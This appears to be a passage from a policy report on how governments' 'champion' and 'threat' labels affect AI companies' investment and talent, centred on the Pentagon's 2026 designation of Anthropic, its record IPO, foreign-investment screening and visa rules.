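| | How companies are chosen | What they receive | What they give up | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Officials named a team in 2017; they now often back companies that have already succeeded | State customers and cheaper computing power | Control over what public models refuse, and the freedom to sell to foreigners | Officials decide and companies usually comply |
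| France and the EU | France favours Mistral; the AI Act covers any sufficiently capable model | Public investment and a military agreement | Little to France in public; the act's duties if a model is covered | The Commission decides and courts can review |
| South Korea | A contest with published weights for each part | Chips, data and later possibly equity | Ready-made foreign components and secrecy about the model | The ministry reviews its own decision |
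| UAE | The UAE backs G42 and Washington approves its chips | Advanced American chips | Chinese equipment and investments, plus reports to Washington | The two governments negotiate |

G42 and the Korean teams knew most of their obligations before the chips arrived, whereas the Pentagon already relied on Claude when it demanded new terms from Anthropic. Setting conditions early doesn't prevent every dispute, as Naver found, but it lets a company turn down the deal before either side depends on the other.

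The Korean and European cases also suggest that the body promoting a company should not also judge it. The Korean ministry designed the contest, ran it and ruled on Motif's complaint. At the Pentagon, the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote the assessment of the company's risk. The European Commission is further removed from Mistral, though France can still lobby it.

These comparisons don't show that Washington would have avoided its clashes by copying another country. A Chinese company that doesn't sue may agree with the government or may expect to lose, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Some of the conflict in Washington is visible only because Anthropic could fight the government in court. The United States also has five frontier companies and a military that was already using their models, so it has more occasions for a dispute than France has with Mistral.

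A company's size and resources also affect whether it can refuse a government's terms. G42 cannot replace American chips, and Motif had raised only $17 million. Anthropic had enough money and customers to turn down the Pentagon and sue it in two courts. A company the size of Motif that objected to a government's terms would probably leave the programme quietly, and few people abroad would hear about it.

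## What the labels do to investment

Anthropic could afford to turn down the Pentagon because almost all its money came from elsewhere. Contracting records show the Pentagon paid the company only $2 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, although their two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have been less than 1% of that.

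If an AI company sells mainly to businesses, a threat designation does limited damage through lost government sales. It can do much more damage if it frightens those businesses or the investors who pay for data centres. Champion status can have the opposite effect, because lenders may charge a company less interest if they expect the government to rescue it.

### What Anthropic said it could lose

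When Anthropic sued on 9 March, three of its executives gave estimates in court declarations. *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*, a Reuters story reprinted by Republic World, lists these estimates.

| Executive | What was at risk | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | 2026 revenue across the whole business | "Multiple billions of dollars" |
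| Krishna Rao | Revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50 to 100% of it |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | Yearly revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy | All expected yearly revenue from the public sector in 2026 | Over $500 million |
| Paul Smith, chief commercial officer | Future sales through a partner that switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million |
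| Paul Smith | Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| Paul Smith | A contract that a customer paused | $15 million |
| Paul Smith | A financial technology company's contract, cut from $10 million | $5 million |

Smith's examples add up to about $300 million, or roughly 2% of a year's revenue at February's rate. That fits the complaint, which put "hundreds of millions of dollars" at near-term risk (Fortune, 2026). Rao's figure is much larger because he allowed for customers taking a "maximal reading" of the government's actions, under which no military supplier could do any business with Anthropic. Judge Lin blocked that ban 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised it. Nobody can check Rao's forecast, because the conditions he assumed did not last.

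Anthropic had been more reassuring in public. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected". He was describing what the designation legally covered, while Rao was estimating what customers might do out of caution, so both could be right. But each had a reason for his emphasis, since Amodei was trying to keep customers and Rao was trying to persuade a judge.

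A customer can sensibly leave even if it thinks the government is probably bluffing. Suppose a contractor earns $100 million a year in profit from Pentagon work and could replace Claude for $500,000. If it sees a 1% chance of losing a year of that work by keeping Claude, its expected loss is $1 million, so it should switch.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that defence contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and that many were looking to end it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban* reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court that a financial company had stopped talks over a $50 million contract and that a drug company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months. Some of these cases may overlap with Smith's. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, though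 this doesn't mean that they stopped buying.

### What it cost other suppliers

Contractors could not remove Claude just by cancelling a subscription. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other technology trade associations joined, explains that some companies had used Claude to write code for their own products and could no longer tell which parts it had written. Others used it to test their software for the security certificates that government work requires.

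A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, but the associations reported that officials were asking contractors to start within days or weeks. Replacing Claude would take at least six months in some cases, and some companies had found no adequate substitute for particular tasks. Contractors also did not know whether a cloud company that worked for the military could still offer Claude to its civilian customers.

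The associations gave no total for these costs. They were writing in support of Anthropic, and some of their members, including Amazon and Google, are Anthropic shareholders. Microsoft (2026) filed its own brief for Anthropic on 10 March. It too had mixed interests, since it had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic but also sells to the Pentagon. A large Pentagon supplier has an obvious reason not to oppose the Pentagon in court, so the brief suggests that Microsoft's concern was serious.

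The associations also warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. Companies with large civilian businesses have the most reason to do so because, unlike missile makers, they can do without Pentagon contracts. If a company earns little from those contracts, even a small chance of a designation that scares off its other customers can outweigh the profit. The Pentagon could lose bids from the commercial companies that Congress has told it to buy from, although the associations did not name a company that had stopped bidding.

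#### Who gained

OpenAI was the most visible winner. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, it announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The Food and Drug Administration work also went to a competitor, which the court did not name.

By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", as Fortune (2026) reported. Having several working suppliers is a benefit, but the Pentagon announced this during a public quarrel and did not explain how it counted workflows. If it moved the easiest ones first, the remaining third may include some that contractors had found no substitute for.

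The Pentagon also did not need the designation to shift work from Anthropic to its competitors, because it had signed agreements with four AI companies in July 2025 and could have moved work among them at any time. Anthropic's competitors gained some sales from the dispute, but their investors also learned that the government might treat their companies the same way.

### The cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return its investors demand. Suppose a company will earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. Investors who want a 10% return will value it at $100 billion. If the risk of another government order makes them want 12%, they will value it at about $83 billion. To raise $10 billion, the company would then have to sell 12% of itself instead of 10%.

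Rao warned in March that the designation could weaken investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise funds. The export order in June gave investors another reason to worry. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that month.

Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, the document a company publishes about its business and risks before selling shares to the public. It said the designation and Trump's order could seriously disrupt its business and cost it revenue, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard. Anthropic added that the government could again impose restrictions like those of June.

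*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute with the Pentagon might also lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic expected some of this damage even if it won in court. It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

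These warnings are weak evidence of actual harm. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that such language is routine, especially for government contractors. The same prospectus showed rapidly growing sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

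### The listing of 19 November 2026

Investors kept raising their estimate of Anthropic's value during the dispute.

| Date | Money raised | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026, two weeks before the designation | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Late May, before the export order | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| 19 November, at the offer price | About $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
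| 19 November, at the end of the day | — | About $1.75 trillion |

The May figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The listing was the largest on record. It raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Eight weeks before the listing, the D.C. Circuit had upheld one of the Pentagon's designations. A request for a rehearing was still undecided the day after the listing, according to Morse.

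The listing shows that a threat designation does not necessarily cut an AI company off from capital. The designation may still have hurt Anthropic, but nobody knows what the company would have been worth without it. Demand for AI was growing so fast that Anthropic could have set a record even if the designation had reduced its value by billions.

Even a large loss from the designation would have been hard to see in the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and that value had fallen by about $260 billion by the close. A $50 billion loss from the designation would have been less than a fifth of that drop.

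The first-day rise of 17% is even less informative. The banks that set the offer price and the investors who paid it already knew about the designation, which was almost nine months old. The rise shows only that demand was stronger than the offer price implied, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Investors were also judging a much weaker measure than the one Hegseth had announced. By November, contractors could use Claude for civilian work, other agencies could buy it, and the June export order was no longer in force. If the courts had upheld the ban on all commercial activity, the listing might have gone very differently.

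#### A better test

Customers' spending would be a better guide to the designation's effect than the value of the whole company. A researcher could compare defence contractors with similar companies that do no military work, before and after 27 February. Suppose spending on Claude rose by 20% among the contractors and by 60% among the others. If spending in the two groups had been growing at the same rate before, the gap of 40 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect on contractors. The contractors' spending on OpenAI's models would show how much of the lost business went to a competitor. Anthropic and its cloud partners have much of the data, but they would need to share it with an independent researcher.

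This comparison would miss any harm that affected both groups, such as general nervousness about Anthropic. Now that the company is listed, its share price could help measure that harm. If a court finally overturns the designation, researchers can compare how Anthropic's shares move that day with how other AI shares move.

They would have to allow for what investors already expected. If investors had thought a victory 60% likely, the share price would already include 60% of its value. A 1% rise on the day would then reflect the remaining 40%, so the full effect of removing the designation would be about 2.5% of the company's value.

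### Limits on foreign money

Governments also restrict who may invest in an AI company, whether they want to protect it as a national champion or contain it as a security threat. American and Chinese rules now restrict both inbound and outbound AI investment.

| Rules | What they restrict | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| US screening of foreign investors | Foreign control of American companies, and smaller stakes in sensitive ones that come with a board seat or access to technology | Small passive holdings, such as most purchases on a stock exchange |
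| US limits on investment in Chinese AI | Stakes in developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Publicly traded shares, and many investments in developers of smaller models |
| Chinese screening of foreign investors | Foreign control of companies with important information technology | Many purchases of listed shares |

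An American review of a foreign investment can take up to 105 days if it goes to the president. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion to $965 billion in about that time, so the price a foreign investor agreed to may be badly out of date by the time the deal is approved. In February 2025, Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries that keep their distance from China.

Companies also screen investors themselves. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on security grounds. An Emirati state fund bought about $500 million of the shares. Anthropic's record listing suggests that losing some foreign investors does little harm to a leading American company, though a smaller company with fewer offers would be hurt more.

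The American rules on investing in China took effect in January 2025. Investors must report many deals with developers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so its training computation alone would not have stopped an American fund from investing in its developer. In December 2025 Congress put the rules into law and extended them to more technologies and countries. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations.

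China has screened foreign investment under its current rules since 2021, and used its powers to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus. In April 2026, the press reported that Chinese officials had told AI start-ups, including Moonshot, to refuse American money unless they had permission. If those reports are right, Washington and Beijing are blocking the same investments, Washington to keep American money and expertise out of Chinese AI and Beijing to keep American influence out.

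Chinese AI companies can get money from their own state instead, but there is less of it. China set up a national AI fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), roughly an eighth of what Anthropic raised in its May round. Some developers have turned to the stock market. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the American investment rules let Americans buy its traded shares, even though American exporters need a licence to supply the company.

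Restricting an AI company's customers can also hurt its investors, wherever they live, because a company with fewer potential customers is worth less. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that Washington could limit AI companies' dealings with China and that Beijing could respond by limiting access to American models.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

The clearest dispute over financing a national champion began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could help finance the company's chips and data centres. A guarantee would lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against the same equipment. Within hours, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied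 her point.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five frontier companies and that if one failed, others would replace it. Altman also said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, though he supported guarantees for American chip factories. In October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The tax credit would be a subsidy, but it would not protect lenders if OpenAI failed.

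People took the question seriously because of the amounts involved. Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and expected its annualized revenue to be just over $20 billion by the end of 2025.

A guarantee can reduce interest rates even if the government never announces it. Suppose a lender wants to earn 5% on average from a one-year loan of $100. The borrower has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the lender would recover only $40. The lender has to charge 12.2%, because a 90% chance of receiving $112.20 and a 10% chance of receiving $40 average about $105.

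Now suppose the lender thinks there is an even chance that the government will repay the full $100 if the borrower fails. The lender then expects to recover an average of $70 after a failure, so it needs to charge only 8.9%. The borrower saves more than three percentage points, although no official has promised anything. Taxpayers take on an expected cost of $3, because they have a 5% chance of having to cover a $60 loss.

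Official denials don't always remove this expectation. Before 2008, the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told investors that the government did not guarantee their debts. Investors lent to them cheaply anyway because they expected a rescue, and the Treasury rescued both companies in September 2008. Sacks's argument works well if one AI company fails because of its own mistakes, but less well if demand for AI is disappointing across the industry, since all five companies and their lenders would then be in trouble at the same time.

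#### Overbuilding

Cheap credit can lead companies to build things that aren't worth their cost. In the example above, a data centre with an expected return of 10% would be a bad investment at an interest rate of 12.2% but a good one at 8.9%, so the belief in a rescue would be enough to get it built. China's shipbuilding drive similarly produced subsidised yards that later stood idle.

Overbuilt infrastructure can still be useful later. American telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt, but later internet companies used the cable cheaply. But much of a data centre's cost is in chips, which become outdated within several years. The power lines and buildings last much longer, so public guarantees for them would be less risky than guarantees for chips.

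A government that wants more data centres than private lenders will finance could offer an explicit guarantee, charge a fee for it and limit the total. In the example, the government would be certain to cover lenders' losses under an explicit guarantee, so a 10% chance of losing $60 would give it an expected cost of $6 per $100, which a $6 fee would cover. An unspoken guarantee brings in no fee and has no limit. It also favours companies on good terms with the government, because lenders are more likely to expect a rescue for a company that officials praise than for one they have called a security risk.

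## What the labels do to talent

An AI company can usually replace an investor more easily than a researcher, because few people know how to train a frontier model. Many of those who work for American companies come from abroad, including from China, the country Washington most fears as a rival. When Mark Zuckerberg introduced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who would join it. All were immigrants and seven came from China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Star. A rule that keeps foreigners away from a company's models may therefore make it harder for the company to build good ones.

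### Who builds American AI

The best public figures cover groups close to the frontier companies, not their whole research staff. Immigrants make up about 14% of the US population. Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on *Forbes*'s list of top AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. According to Lawfare, roughly 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers are foreign-born.

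The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo, sampled 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Among authors working at American institutions, 31% had earned that degree in the United States and 27% in China. When MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022, the share of all authors at Chinese institutions had more than doubled to 28%, compared with 42% at American institutions.

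The supply of researchers has since shifted further towards China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten universities where the most researchers at a 2025 conference had studied as undergraduates were Chinese. Conference authors include many academics, so these figures are a better guide to whom companies could hire than to whom they employ.

Chinese researchers who had already settled in America have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for China and three had gone elsewhere. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so a country can keep most of its researchers and still lose someone who builds a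 serious competitor.

The fall in new arrivals is a bigger problem for the United States. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. About half of the total drop therefore came in the last year. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and could rely on it for some time.

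### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

China needs American training less than it used to. In April 2025 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, studied the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of those whose careers they could trace, 55.2% had never held a position outside China. Their June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 researchers, and the share is similar at 53.5% (145 of 271).

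Another 80 authors had worked or studied at an American institution. They are the most cited group in the study, and most of them now live in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that America struggles to keep the people it trains.

The Hoover study's finding is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's because the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and looked at who had left, while the Hoover study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. The Hoover sample was bound to include many who had gone home, so it can't show what share of Chinese researchers in America leave. It is better evidence that shutting Chinese students out of American universities would not have deprived DeepSeek of most of its staff.

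### A nationality rule inside one team

Security agencies have reason to worry about foreign staff. A foreign government can offer a researcher money, appeal to patriotism or threaten relatives at home. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of stealing the company's AI secrets while he pursued business ventures in China. One person with enough access can do this kind of damage even if everyone else is loyal.

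The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied the most direct remedy by requiring a licence even for the company's own foreign employees.

| Team member | From 12 June | From 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer born in Ohio | Free to use both models | Free to use both models |
| Scientist from Beijing, now a US citizen | Free to use both models | Free to use both models |
| British researcher on a work visa | Needs a licence for both | Needs a licence for Fable 5 only |
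| Indian engineer waiting for permanent residence | Needs a licence for both | Needs a licence for Fable 5 only |
| Canadian who works from Toronto | Needs a licence for both | Needs a licence for Fable 5 only |

The rule sorts people by immigration status, which is a poor guide to risk. It would have stopped the Briton and let the scientist from Beijing keep working, although Chinese intelligence could probably pressure the scientist more easily. The Indian engineer might wait longest for full access, because per-country limits on permanent residence create very long queues for Indians.

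The team would also have struggled to repair Fable 5's safeguards, as officials were demanding, because three of the five people in the example could not have tested the model. Any two colleagues would have had to check each other's status before looking at the same output.

The change in the third column comes from the partial release of 26 June, which covered Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. It was odd to let foreign staff use the less restricted model first.

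The order may have lasting effects on how companies organise work. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a broad reading of the order could require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure, inside or outside the United States. A narrower reading is that Commerce cared only about the models' hacking abilities. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

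Companies can break the law by applying such controls clumsily, as well as by checking too little. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export compliance checks had discriminated against some non-citizens.

### What happened when scientists became suspects

The United States has already treated a large group of researchers as a security problem. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage, but the department mostly pursued academics for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. Investigators openly examined about 150 academic scientists, and prosecutors charged two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, whose research group dispersed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later. The department stopped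 using the initiative's name in early 2022.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure the effect on scientists of Chinese descent. The researchers searched a large database of academic papers for authors with one of 832 common Chinese surnames. They counted an author as having left the United States if the first paper gave an American address and later papers gave only foreign ones.

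*Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period. Departures increased by 75% after the Justice Department's China Initiative began, and the share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

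It is harder to say how much of this the China Initiative caused. The 2022 preprint gives yearly counts of moves to China alone, and the totals below combine its four groups of disciplines.

| Year | Moves from the US to China | Change over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 715 | — |
| 2018 | 1,062 | Up 49% |
| 2021 | 1,490 | Up 40% |

On these figures, moves to China grew slightly faster after 2018 in absolute numbers but more slowly in percentage terms. Chinese universities were offering more money and prestige throughout the period, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years. A comparison with Indian or European scientists in America would help separate these influences, but the preprint doesn't include one. The surname method also counts Americans with Chinese names as Chinese scientists and misses some women who changed their names when they married.

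Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. An Asian American scholars' group circulated the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, so people the initiative had affected were more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the harm.

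People who think about leaving also may not leave, and most of the top AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed in America through the same years. The survey left out people who worked in industry, who depend less on federal grants. Its most relevant finding for AI companies may be that 86% of respondents thought it had become harder to recruit top international students, since those students are the companies' future applicants.

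Suspicion can also damage the work of people who stay. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. After the investigations, scientists who had collaborated with China published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less influence. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said their research had suffered, and two had lost their funding for several years.

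### Visas and travel bans

In September 2025 Trump announced a $100,000 fee for certain new H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign specialists. The fee mainly applied to people outside the United States. A company did not have to pay it to hire a foreign student graduating from Stanford, but would owe $100,000 to bring in a similar researcher from London.

Twenty states challenged the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, and a federal judge ruled in their favour on 8 June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). In September Trump extended the fee to September 2027, but the government still could not collect it, according to a running update by the law firm Brown Immigration Law, *President Trump Extends $100,000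 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027*. The dispute may reach the Supreme Court, because another district court has upheld the fee. That case is before the D.C. Circuit (Littler, *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy*).

A frontier company could easily afford the fee. Anthropic had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Even if the fee had applied to all of them, the total would have been $21.9 million, less than a day's revenue at February's rate. A university or a small start-up would find it much harder to pay, and both train people whom the large companies later hire.

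The administration has also proposed two changes that may matter more. One is a separate fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions. The other would end the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing their jobs. Without it, a researcher who fell out with an employer would have far less time to find a new one.

Anthropic mentioned immigration twice in its prospectus. It made the common complaint that restrictive policy could make hiring harder. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treated this as a sign of how much damage the policy was doing. Anthropic also warned that its public positions on AI could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Rahman reports no case in which officials did this, but the risk alone may lead a foreign researcher to choose another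 employer.

China limits foreign travel by some of its AI experts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Other outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Travel limits can keep experts in China, but they may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, because they might not be able to leave again.

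Beijing has reason to be careful, because it relies on private companies and on young engineers who have other options. Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as China's large technology companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). The Cairo Review argues that a laboratory that lost its best researchers after a state takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

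### What employees did about the Pentagon dispute

American researchers also reacted to the government's treatment of Anthropic. In late February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief.

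These were statements of opinion, and signing did not commit anyone to leave. At least one person did leave. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported in June that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it was trying to recruit. That is plausible, but the available count of researchers' moves supports it only slightly. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026), a machine-compiled scan of press reports, found 38 such moves between frontier companies from January 2025 to August 2026. Three people from Google DeepMind and two from OpenAI joined Anthropic in 2026. The scan doesn't establish why they moved, and it misses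 departures the press didn't report.

Meta's 2025 hiring drive had a much larger effect. It attracted 14 researchers from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind, half of all the moves in the scan, and Meta offered some recruits very large pay packages. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how many candidates accepted its job offers before and after 27 February.

A company can also lose staff by calling a country a threat. The Chinese physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025. The Star reports that Anthropic's statements about China were part of the reason, and Yao wrote that they accounted for about 40% of his decision.

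Foreign employees may be less likely to resign in protest, because an H-1B worker who quits without another job can soon lose the right to stay in the country. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they agree with their employer or the government.

### Vetting people and dividing access

A company can reduce the danger from insiders without excluding foreigners. It can vet employees individually or limit what any one employee can access, whatever their nationality.

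Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign nationals, and that each foreign national has a 0.5% chance of being a spy and each citizen a 0.1% chance. The company should then expect 2.6 spies, two of them foreign nationals. The table compares ways it could protect its model weights.

| Policy | Expected spies with access to the weights | Researchers who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
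| Everyone has access | 2.6 | 0 |
| Only the 600 citizens may work there | 0.6 | 400 |
| Only 50 people have access, with the same mix of nationalities | 0.13 | 0 |
| Only 50 people have access, all of them citizens | 0.05 | 0 |

These probabilities are invented and deliberately assume that foreigners are five times as risky as citizens. Even so, limiting access to 50 people reduces the risk more than dismissing every foreigner. Restricting those 50 to citizens reduces it further, but by much less. In practice, a spy would try hard to get into the group, so the company would still need to vet its members.

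Dividing access protects model weights better than it protects ideas, because most researchers need to use a model but don't need a copy of it. A researcher who knows which training methods failed can take that knowledge home without copying a file, and people who train a model together have to discuss what failed. If the company divides its teams too finely, they will repeat one another's mistakes.

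A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, and the government rarely grants foreigners even limited access to classified material, so requiring a clearance for everyone on a project would exclude nearly all foreigners. A check that foreigners can pass would instead look for undisclosed employers, unexplained money and ties to a foreign military or intelligence service. Researchers who fail it should be able to see the unclassified reasons and respond to them.

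Some people would still fail, and a Chinese researcher with close family in Beijing might find it harder to pass than a Canadian. Officials could reasonably deny a researcher who failed access to the weights of a model with exceptional hacking capabilities. The researcher would still have plenty to work on. The June order did not guarantee that to a Briton or a Canadian whose job depended on those two models.
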